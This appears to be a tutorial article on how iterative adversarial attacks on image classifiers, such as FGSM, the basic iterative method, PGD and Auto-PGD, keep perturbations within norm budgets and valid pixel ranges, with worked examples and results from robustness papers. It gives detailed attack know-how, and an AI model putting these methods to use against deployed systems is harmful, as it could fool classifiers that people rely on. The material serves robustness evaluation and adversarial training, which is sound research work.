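# How iterative adversarial attacks keep perturbations within bounds: projection, clipping and gradient masking

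## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what limits is it held to?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The input is usually an image to be classified, and noise that a person can hardly see can change a correct label to an absurd one. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such a change. Most strong attacks are iterative, meaning that they repeatedly alter the image slightly and compute how the model's output responds. Any alteration can make the total change too large or push a pixel outside the valid brightness range, so an iterative attack needs a way to stay within these limits.

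### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. In CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 coordinates, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The network uses these coordinates to compute one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest probability.

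A loss function measures how wrong that answer is. The most common one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and optimises the input, as Yu describes in *Optimization for Data Science*. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to three pixel values is (2, 0, −5). Raising the first value by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss, lowering the third by 0.01 adds about 0.05, and changing the second slightly has almost no effect for now. To push the network towards an error, the attacker would therefore raise the first value and lower the third.

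Computing this gradient requires white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries. Few real attackers know as much as a white-box attacker, but assuming they do tests a system against the worst case. The assumption also gives the attacker less of an advantage than it seems to, because, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the results against the original.

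*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For a natural input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The perturbation is the difference, δ = x′ − x. Papers disagree on whether the model must also classify x correctly; here it must. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must predict a specific wrong class that the attacker chose in advance.

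### Measuring the change

The distance D is nearly always a norm of δ, a single number that measures the size of a list of numbers. Four norms are in common use, and they can give considerably different sizes for the same perturbation.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many coordinates change | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
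| L2 | the ordinary Euclidean length | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 |
| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.04 |

(L0 is a norm only by courtesy: doubling δ leaves it at 2, whereas a true norm would double. On colour images Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, not changed colour values.)

The number ε is the budget, and the norm ball is the set of all perturbations of size at most ε. The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1 (Croce and Hein, 2021, *Mind the Box*). The L∞ budget means that no colour value may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

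The three budgets allow different perturbations. Shifting all 3,072 coordinates by the full 8/255 that the L∞ budget allows gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. Using the whole L2 budget on one coordinate moves it by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. An L1 budget of 12 allows an attack to change 12 coordinates from 0 to 1, or every coordinate by about 1/255. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little without both the norm and the budget.

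### The norm bound and the pixel box

The perturbed image x + δ must also be a valid image, so each of its coordinates must lie between 0 and 1 (or between 0 and 255 if the values are unscaled), whatever the value of ε. This range, applied to every coordinate, is called the pixel box.

The norm bound and the pixel box are both inequalities on δ, but only the norm bound is a matter of choice. Researchers decide how much change counts as small, and one could reasonably defend 4/255 instead of 8/255. An attack that exceeds ε still produces a real picture, but it doesn't meet the terms of the test. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack on a defence said to be robust up to an L2 norm of 1.5 must stay below 1.5 to count as a break. The pixel box is the range of values an image can have, so an attack that exceeds it produces numbers that can't be displayed as an image.

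How much the box matters depends on the image. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a mid-grey value of 0.5 can move by the full budget in either direction, so the box has no effect. A value of 0.99 can fall by 0.031 but rise by only 0.01. The allowed set contains the perturbations in the norm ball that also leave a valid image. Croce and Hein show that this set can differ markedly in shape from the norm ball, especially for L1, where the budget is large.

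### Projection and clipping

When a step moves the perturbation outside a set, the attack can bring it back by projection, which replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point inside it and leaves a point already inside unchanged. "Nearest" refers to Euclidean distance unless stated otherwise, whatever norm defines the set.

Clipping is a simpler operation that limits each coordinate separately to an interval. For example, clipping 1.02 to the interval from 0 to 1 gives 1.

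Clipping a point to a box is exactly the same as projecting it onto the box. Yu argues that the squared distance to a point in the box is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the limits on one coordinate do not involve the others, so minimising each term separately minimises the sum. If a coordinate lies beyond one end of its interval, the nearest allowed value is that end, which is also the value clipping gives. This applies to both the pixel box and the L∞ ball, which is a box centred on zero because no coordinate of δ may exceed ε in size.

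Projection onto the other norm balls differs from clipping. For δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04) again, with an L2 length of 0.05 and an L2 budget of 0.025, the projection halves every coordinate and gives (0.015, 0, −0.02). Clipping both nonzero coordinates to a size of about 0.0177 would also reduce the length to 0.025. But the result, (0.0177, 0, −0.0177), is slightly farther from δ and has a different direction, because clipping makes the first and third coordinates equal in size when the third was larger. Projection onto the L1 ball subtracts the same amount from the size of every coordinate, stopping at zero, so coordinates no larger than that amount become zero. With an L1 budget of 0.03, the amount is 0.02 and δ becomes (0.01, 0, −0.02).

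The L0 "ball" is awkward to work with because it is not convex and the nearest point in it need not be unique. For example, averaging two perturbations that each change one pixel can give a perturbation that changes two.

### The first attack

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began this line of work and introduced the term "adversarial examples". It posed the search for them as the optimisation problem of finding the δ of smallest L2 norm such that the model assigns x + δ to a chosen class l and every coordinate of x + δ lies between 0 and 1. The attack used neither projection nor clipping as a separate step.

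The demand that the model answer "l" is hard to impose directly on a neural network. So they turned it into a penalty and minimised

c · |δ| + loss(x + δ, l), with x + δ inside the pixel box,

where the loss is low when the model favours class l, and the constant c sets how much the size of the perturbation weighs against it. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small perturbation that still worked. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. They used its box-constrained form, L-BFGS-B, which, as Carlini and Wagner note, supports such limits natively. The attacker gives the optimiser a lower and an upper bound for every pixel and has no further work to do on validity.

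It worked on every network and every sample they tried. One figure shows assorted photographs that the network AlexNet labels "ostrich" after the change. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole pixel range, left the digits barely readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the network they targeted to zero, because the direction of a change affects accuracy far more than its size does.

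### Fixed budget or smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would succeed. An attack can also set a maximum size and look for the most harmful perturbation within it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than a hundred attack implementations, sorts gradient-based attacks into these two families.

A fixed-budget attack searches for the δ that maximizes the loss while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the image valid. The standard example is projected gradient descent (PGD). A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer while keeping the image valid. Examples include the L-BFGS attack and the later Carlini-Wagner attack.

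A fixed-budget attack must keep the norm of the perturbation within a preset bound ε, while a minimum-norm attack has no preset bound and instead minimises the norm. Both must keep the pixel values of the perturbed image within the valid range.

Researchers also use different metrics for the two families. For a fixed-budget attack, they normally report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a valid adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 540 of those 900. The attack success rate is 60% and the robust accuracy is 36%. Cinà and colleagues instead divide by all inputs and count the original mistakes as successes with a perturbation of size zero,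 which would give a success rate of 64% here. Robust accuracy is 36% under either convention, so it is safer to compare across papers.

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and papers usually report the mean or median. The fraction of distances below a given ε is also the attack's success rate at that ε. One run therefore gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, while an attack with a fixed ε needs a new run for each point.

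Either way, the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might find an adversarial example near an image on which this attack failed. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with proving a lower bound, which is sound but much harder in practice.

Outside evaluation, these attacks are mainly used for adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early version of this on MNIST to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Their small network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone, but only when they perturbed the network's internal layers as well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) judged the approach impractical at that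 stage because each training step required a constrained optimisation that took a lot of computation. Defenders therefore also had reason to want faster ways of keeping perturbations within the limits.

### Does a small norm mean a small change?

These limits use a norm to approximate how similar two images look to people, and the approximation is poor. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that closeness in norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

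A photograph that is slightly rotated or shifted looks the same, even though nearly every pixel value changes. Two CIFAR-10 images altered this way fooled a classifier. Each was at an L2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original, over thirty times the usual limit, so an attack confined to a norm ball of the usual size could not find them.

Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label images. Some saw originals, some saw images perturbed to fool only a model, and some saw images perturbed by the same amount to fool people as well. With L∞ changes of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, people correctly labeled 91% of the originals, 79% of the images meant to fool only a model, and 36% of those meant to fool people too. With L2 changes of 6, the figures were 93%, 89% and 57%. On MNIST, hand edits to about 4.5% of the pixels cut human accuracy from 95% to 3%.

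The CIFAR-10 perturbations were large by today's standards. The L∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit, and the L2 change of 6 is twelve times. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people may be impossible to fool at lower thresholds. But even a perturbation with a small norm can change what a person sees. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of erasing a few important edges.

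*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead bounds attacks by LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on two images and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. But a distance computed with a neural network can itself be attacked, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse the judgements of such metrics.

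Evaluators keep using norms mainly because anyone can compute them and get the same result. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited", but defend it because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Position* that robustness within a norm ball is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. These arguments require ε to be small enough that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. If a perturbation within the budget makes a 3 look like an 8 to human readers, the model is right to change its answer.

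## How does projected gradient descent keep a perturbation inside its bound?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a step that raises the model's loss, moves the result back into the allowed set if it falls outside, and repeats. It developed from a one-step attack that was fast enough to use in adversarial training.

### A single step of size ε

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input once, and sets

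x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

The sign function replaces each coordinate of g with +1, −1 or 0. Each coordinate of the image then moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss, or stays unchanged if its gradient is zero. The perturbation is therefore already inside the L∞ ball and needs no projection. The attack still has to clip the image to the valid pixel range, because with ε = 8 a pixel at 250 could reach 258.

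*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* explains the attack's strength with a linear model, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds the results. With n coordinates and weights of average size m, the attack shifts that sum by εmn. The shift grows with n while the perturbation's L∞ size stays at ε, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the single step is the worst perturbation in the whole L∞ ball. When such a classifier was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, the step raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the step only approximates the worst perturbation, but at the same ε one network still misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

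### Why use the sign of the gradient?

A small step s changes the loss by about g · s, the sum of each coordinate of the gradient g times the corresponding coordinate of s. The steepest step of size α is the one that makes this sum largest, and it depends on the norm used to measure size.

Under L∞, each coordinate may move by up to α independently of the others. The term gᵢsᵢ is at most α|gᵢ|, reached when sᵢ has size α and the same sign as gᵢ. The steepest step is therefore α · sign(g), which raises the loss by about α times the L1 norm of g.

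Under L2, the limit α applies to the length of the whole step s, so moving further along one coordinate leaves less room to move along the others. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, g · s is at most the length of g times the length of s, with equality only when s points in the same direction as g. The steepest step is therefore α · g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length α.

For the gradient (2, 0, −5) from the earlier example and α = 0.01, the L∞ step is (0.01, 0, −0.01), which adds about 0.07 to the loss. Shrinking the raw gradient to fit the same L∞ limit gives (0.004, 0, −0.01) and adds only 0.058, because the first coordinate moves less than half as far as the limit allows. The L2 step of length 0.01 is about (0.0037, 0, −0.0093) and adds 0.054. The L∞ step adds more, but its L2 length is 0.014, which is over the L2 limit of 0.01.

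Both rules discard the gradient's overall magnitude, so α alone sets the length of the step unless the gradient is zero. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), which attacks neural networks that decode radio signals, uses the L2 rule. It rescales the gradient to length one, multiplies it by α, adds the result to the perturbation and projects the sum onto the L2 ball.

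Rescaling departs from the textbook method, which adds a multiple of the raw gradient. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that taking the sign is the same as dividing each coordinate of the gradient by its own absolute value. A sign attack is therefore a projected gradient method in which each coordinate has its own step size, determined only by the current gradient. This worsens convergence when the attack takes many steps.

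### From one step to many

The one-step attack trusts a single gradient over the whole budget. By the time a pixel has moved 8 grey levels, the gradient at the original image may no longer point the right way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took smaller steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

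xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) ),

where gₜ is the gradient at the current image xₜ. The clip works on each colour value separately:

Clip(v) = min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, v } }.

Here v is the value after the step and x is the original value. The inner maximum raises v if it is below 0 or x − ε, and the outer minimum lowers it if it is above 255 or x + ε. This single operation enforces both the norm bound and the valid pixel range.

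Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one grey level per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8. They chose this number by rule of thumb to let the image reach the edge of the ball without too much computation. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the one-step attack halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network even at the smallest ε, but did little more damage until ε passed 32. The iterative method did better for every ε below 48, and its finer perturbations left the picture intact.

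### A worked example in grey levels

Suppose three pixels have the values 100, 3 and 250, with ε = 8 and a step of 4, and the gradient keeps the same signs throughout, so the attack pushes the first and third pixels up and the second down. An arrow marks a value that clipping changed.

| | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 3 | 250 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 0 to 11 | 242 to 255 |
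| Step 1 | 104 | −1 → 0 | 254 |
| Step 2 | 108 | −4 → 0 | 258 → 255 |
| Step 3 | 112 → 108 | −4 → 0 | 259 → 255 |
| Total perturbation | +8 | −3 | +5 |

The norm bound stops the first pixel at 108, but the other two reach the limit of the valid pixel range before they have changed by the full 8 allowed. The third step changes nothing because clipping reverses every pixel's move.

### Clip the total change, not each step

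Kurakin's clip compares the new value with the original image every time, and that comparison is what bounds the total. When Carlini and Wagner describe the same method, they print it differently:

x′ᵢ = x′ᵢ₋₁ − clip_ε( α · sign(∇loss(x′ᵢ₋₁)) ).

The formula has a minus sign because this is the targeted form of the attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. The clip now applies only to the step. Each coordinate of the step has size α or zero, so if α is below ε, the clip never changes anything, and nothing limits the sum of the steps. With a step of 4 and ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps moving up would reach 112 after three steps and 140 after ten, a change of 40, or five times ε. The formula also doesn't keep pixels within their valid range.

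Carlini and Wagner's formula almost certainly contains a notation error, because their sentence describes clipping the result, as Kurakin's formula does. Their formula also starts from x′₀ = 0, which would make sense if x′ were a perturbation, but it then evaluates the loss with x′ as the image. Anyone who programmed the formula as printed would get an attack with no norm bound and a misleadingly high success rate.

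It is equally correct to write the update in terms of the perturbation, as long as the clip surrounds the sum. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) does this:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(gₜ) ), with each coordinate limited to the interval from −ε to ε.

The open-source attack library CleverHans combines the two forms. After each step, its code subtracts the original image, projects the difference onto the norm ball, adds the original back and clips to the pixel range. The step already clips to that range, but the code clips again because, according to a comment in it, subtracting and re-adding the image can introduce small numerical errors.

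An attack does not need to clip to the norm ball if it starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T, because the steps cannot add up to more than ε. Tao and colleagues describe this variant. However, a coordinate reaches the edge of the ball only if it moves in the same direction at every step, so after one early step in the wrong direction it can no longer get there.

### PGD and the random start

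Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the update in a general form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) ),

where Π is projection onto the allowed images around x. Under L∞ this is the clip from Kurakin's method, and other norms need a different projection. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, hence "descent" in the name.

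In practice, PGD adds a random start to the basic iterative method. It begins at a point drawn uniformly from the norm ball around the original image, instead of at the image itself. CleverHans therefore implements the two attacks as one, with a switch for the random start. The random start makes clipping essential whatever the step size, because a coordinate that starts at +6 has only 2 levels left before it reaches a budget of 8.

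A random start also lets the evaluator run the attack several times from different points and count an image as robust only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues used such restarts to explore the loss around individual images, with 100,000 starts for each of five examples per dataset. The runs ended at maxima about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet the loss at these maxima was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does.

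The number of steps and restarts affects the measured robustness considerably. The next table gives the accuracy of their two adversarially trained networks. Only the attack changes from row to row.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 levels | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| One step | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps | – | 93.2% |
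| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | – | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | – | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, each step moved a pixel value by 2 levels. A value that starts at −8 relative to the original image has to move 16 levels to reach +8, and seven steps cover only 14, which may partly explain why 20 steps did better. On MNIST, the step was 0.01, so 40 steps cover 0.4 of the 0.6 between the two bounds.

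More recent evaluations often set the step size in proportion to the bound ε. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of size ε/4, with three random starts per image, to measure the robust accuracy of small networks on pictures of clothing.

### What repeated projection does to the search

Once a coordinate reaches the edge of its range, any further step outwards is wasted because projection puts the coordinate back. Coordinates away from the edge can still move, and one at the edge can come back in if its gradient changes sign. Projection therefore slows the search, but it rarely makes a step harmful. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tested this with a variant that accepted an update only if it improved the attack's objective after projection. The variant did about as well as the original attack, so projected steps can only rarely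 have failed to improve the objective.

A fixed step size causes more trouble. Suppose a budget of 8, a step of 4 and two pixels that start at their original values. The loss always rises with the first pixel, but it is highest when the second pixel's change is +1. The perturbation then moves as follows:

(0, 0) → (4, 4) → (8, 0) → (8, 4) → (8, 0) → (8, 4) → …

The projection cancels each upward step of the first pixel, while the second pixel overshoots the best value in one direction and then in the other. If the model makes an error at (8, 1) but not at (8, 0) or (8, 4), the attack will never find it at this step size, no matter how many steps it takes, though a smaller step size could.

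Tao and colleagues point out that sign steps may fail to converge even on convex problems, which are far easier than those involving neural networks. Their remedy scales each coordinate using accumulated past gradients. Because its step size varies, it needs a projection to keep the perturbation within its bound.

The same behaviour makes a flat loss curve hard to interpret. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rises quickly and then levels off, and Durgule's curves also flattened before the twentieth step. A flat curve could mean that the attack has reached a maximum, or only that it is moving back and forth around one. Durgule also found similar average loss curves for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies.

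### Stopping when the search repeats itself

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) used these loops to save computation. In plain PGD, with a fixed step size and no momentum, the next perturbation depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it will repeat the same sequence forever. No point in that sequence fooled the model the first time, so none will later, and the attack can stop.

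After each step, the algorithm checks whether the model now makes an error. If it does, the attack has succeeded. If not, the algorithm checks whether the current perturbation has occurred before. If it has, the attack has failed. Otherwise, the algorithm records the perturbation and continues. Storing every perturbation in full would take a lot of memory, so the algorithm stores and compares hashes, which are short numbers computed from the perturbations.

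They tested the method on 12 defended models from RobustBench, a public collection of models with standard robustness scores. Each attack ran for at most 1,000 steps per image, with a step size of ε/4. Both versions of PGD stopped as soon as they fooled the model, so the reduction in computation came from images where the attack failed.

Cycle detection cut total steps by 90 to 92% on four of the five ImageNet models and by 42% on the fifth. On one of the first four, the attack took 2.6 million steps instead of 29.4 million. The reductions on CIFAR-10 were about 95%, 96% and 46%. Results varied most on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Steps fell by about 96% on two models but by less than 2% on the other two, where most failed attacks ran the full 1,000 steps without repeating a point. Running time fell by similar amounts, except on those last two models, where checking for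 cycles made the attack very slightly slower.

Robust accuracy was identical to two decimal places with and without cycle detection on all 12 models. This is expected from the argument above, provided that the same input always gives the same gradient. The argument would not hold for a defence that adds random noise on each run, because the attack could then take a different step when it returns to a point.

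The estimate is still an upper bound, because a cycle shows that this run of PGD will fail, but a better attack could still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with PGD was within 1 percentage point of the result from RobustBench's stronger set of attacks on all but one of the ImageNet models, but the gap was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. An evaluator can use the saved steps for new random starts. When Doldo and colleagues tried this on the CIFAR models, it usually lowered measured robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

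### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, objected that standard PGD uses a fixed step size and doesn't adapt to the number of steps left or to whether the loss is still rising. Their attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the search, so the user chooses only the number of steps.

It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the L∞ ball. Wherever a coordinate is, a sign step of that size followed by projection sends it to one end of its range, so the attack begins by trying out distant parts of the allowed set. It then decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve the step. With 100 steps in total these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, which leaves a long period for exploration and allows more frequent changes later. The attack halves the step in either of two cases:

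- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

The second rule guards against cycles. After halving the step size, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which means that each move carries over part of the previous one. Combining this with the norm bound takes two projections. Under L∞, the update is

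z = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) ),

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way from xₜ to z and adds a quarter of the previous move. This combination can lie outside the allowed set even though z, xₜ and xₜ₋₁ all lie inside it. Suppose ε = 8, α = 4, and a coordinate's perturbation has just gone from +2 to +7 while the gradient is still positive. The ordinary step would reach +11, which the first projection reduces to +8. The combination is 7 + 0.75 + 1.25 = 9, and the second projection brings it back to +8.

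Momentum also breaks the loop in the two-pixel example. When the second pixel has just dropped from +4 to 0, plain PGD moves it back to +4. With momentum, it moves by three quarters of that step (+3) minus a quarter of the previous drop (1), and lands on +2. The next position depends on the last two points instead of one, so returning to an earlier point no longer means that the search will repeat. Doldo's stopping rule therefore doesn't apply.

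Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). With the same number of steps and the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD found a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. The average advantage was small, with a robust accuracy of 54.00% against 54.84% for the version of PGD that most often did best. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on models with gradient masking, where the largest step size worked best. Auto-PGD's loss also kept rising past the level where the loss of PGD with momentum flattened out, which suggests that a plateau doesn't mean the attack has found the maximum.

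Doldo and colleagues dispute Auto-PGD's advantage over plain PGD. With 500 steps per image, their plain PGD found a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR models, by 7 to 12 percentage points on four of them. They also argue that Croce and Hein weakened the PGD baseline by splitting its budget into short runs of 100 steps. But gaps that large are hard to reconcile with an average difference of under one point across 43 models, and they may come more from how each group ran Auto-PGD than from its step-size rule. An evaluator can avoid relying on either result by running plain PGD first, then running Auto-PGD on the images the model still classifies correctly.

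## How are the norm bound and the pixel range enforced together?

Kurakin's clip enforces the norm bound and the pixel range in one operation, but it only works for L∞. The L1 and L2 norms limit the perturbation as a whole, so each needs its own projection. Combining that projection with the pixel range also takes more care, because projecting onto the norm ball and then clipping generally doesn't give the nearest valid point.

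Shortening each step so that it never leaves the allowed set can fail as a substitute for projection. Yu gives the example of minimising ½(w₁² + w₂²) over non-negative points with w₁ + w₂ = 1, starting from (1, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0), and any step against it, however short, breaks the condition w₁ + w₂ = 1. The search therefore never moves, although the minimum is at (½, ½). Taking a step of 0.2 to (0.8, 0) and then projecting gives (0.9, 0.1), which is closer to the minimum.

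### Projection onto each norm ball

Let v be the perturbation after an attack step, before projection. The table gives the rule for projecting v onto each ball when v lies outside it, with v = (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) as an example.

| Norm | Projection | Budget in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | clip each coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.3, −0.1) |
| L2 | multiply every coordinate by ε/‖v‖₂ | 0.339 | (0.3, 0.15, −0.05) |
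| L1 | reduce the size of every coordinate by the same amount λ, stopping at zero | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.1, 0) |
| L0 | keep the k largest coordinates and set the rest to zero | k = 1 | (0.6, 0, 0) |

The L1 rule is called soft thresholding. The amount λ is whatever makes the remaining sizes add up to ε, here 0.2.

Rescaling would bring v inside any of the first three balls, but it is the projection only for L2. Suppose ε = 8 grey levels under L∞ and the proposed perturbation is (12, 3, −1). Clipping gives (8, 3, −1). Rescaling by 8/12 gives (8, 2, −0.67), which also satisfies the bound but is slightly farther from the proposal (a Euclidean distance of 4.14 instead of 4) and shrinks two coordinates that were already within the limit. In a real image, a single coordinate 50% over the limit would reduce the change in every other coordinate by a third.

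Under L1, rescaling the example in the table would give (0.3, 0.15, −0.05). This has the same L1 norm as the soft-thresholded result, 0.5, but is farther from v (0.34 instead of 0.30) and leaves every coordinate nonzero. Soft thresholding sets the smallest changes to zero, which helps explain why L1 attacks tend to alter few pixels.

### Adding the pixel box

For L∞, the norm bound and the pixel range together limit the change in coordinate i to the interval from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ), and clipping to this interval is the exact projection. Clipping to the two limits one after the other, in either order, gives the same result because both intervals contain zero and therefore overlap.

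For L1 and L2, the usual shortcut is to project onto the ball and then clip the image to the valid range. The result always satisfies both limits. Because the original pixels were valid, clipping can only move a changed pixel back towards its original value, so it never enlarges the perturbation. The reverse order also works, because shrinking a valid change never takes a pixel out of range. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes this box-first order for L2 and claims only that it finds a valid point.

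For example, two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5 can rise by at most 0.1 and 0.5 before reaching the maximum of 1. The attack step would raise them by (0.6, 0.8), and the norm budget is 0.5.

| Method | L2 result | L2 size | Distance from proposal | L1 result | L1 size | Distance from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then box | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.41 | 0.640 | (0.1, 0.35) | 0.45 | 0.673 |
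| Box, then ball | (0.098, 0.490) | 0.50 | 0.590 | (0.05, 0.45) | 0.50 | 0.652 |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.490) | 0.50 | 0.588 | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.640 |

Projecting onto the L2 ball first halves the proposal to (0.3, 0.4), and clipping then cuts the first pixel's change to 0.1. The second pixel could have used the freed budget, but clipping never increases a change, so the final perturbation has a length of only 0.41. Clipping first uses the whole budget, but the projection then shrinks the first pixel's already small change. This hardly matters here under L2, but under L1 it halves that change from 0.1 to 0.05.

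### Finding the nearest valid point

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, derive the exact projection for L0, L1 and L2. For L1 and L2, they replace the norm bound with a penalty, λ times the size of the perturbation (squared for L2), added to the squared distance from v. The penalised problem then splits into a separate problem for each coordinate. Under L2, coordinate i has to minimise

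(δᵢ − vᵢ)² + λδᵢ²,

and without the pixel range the minimum is at vᵢ/(1 + λ). To respect the range, it is enough to clip that value. This follows from a theorem in Yu's lectures: for a convex function of one variable, clipping the unconstrained minimum to an interval gives the best point in the interval. The theorem fails in two or more dimensions, which is why clipping after an ordinary ball projection doesn't work.

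The solutions are

L2: δᵢ = clip( vᵢ/(1 + λ) )

L1: δᵢ = clip( sign(vᵢ) · max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0) )

where the clip limits δᵢ to between −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. All coordinates share the same λ, so there is only one unknown. If clipping v to the pixel range already brings it within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise λ has to be just large enough for the clipped result to have size ε.

Like ball-then-box, the exact projection shrinks the perturbation and then clips it, but it sets λ so that the perturbation meets the budget after clipping rather than before. In the example, ball-then-box uses λ = 1 for L2 and 0.45 for L1, while the exact projection uses about 0.633 and 0.4. These smaller values let the second pixel keep more of its change.

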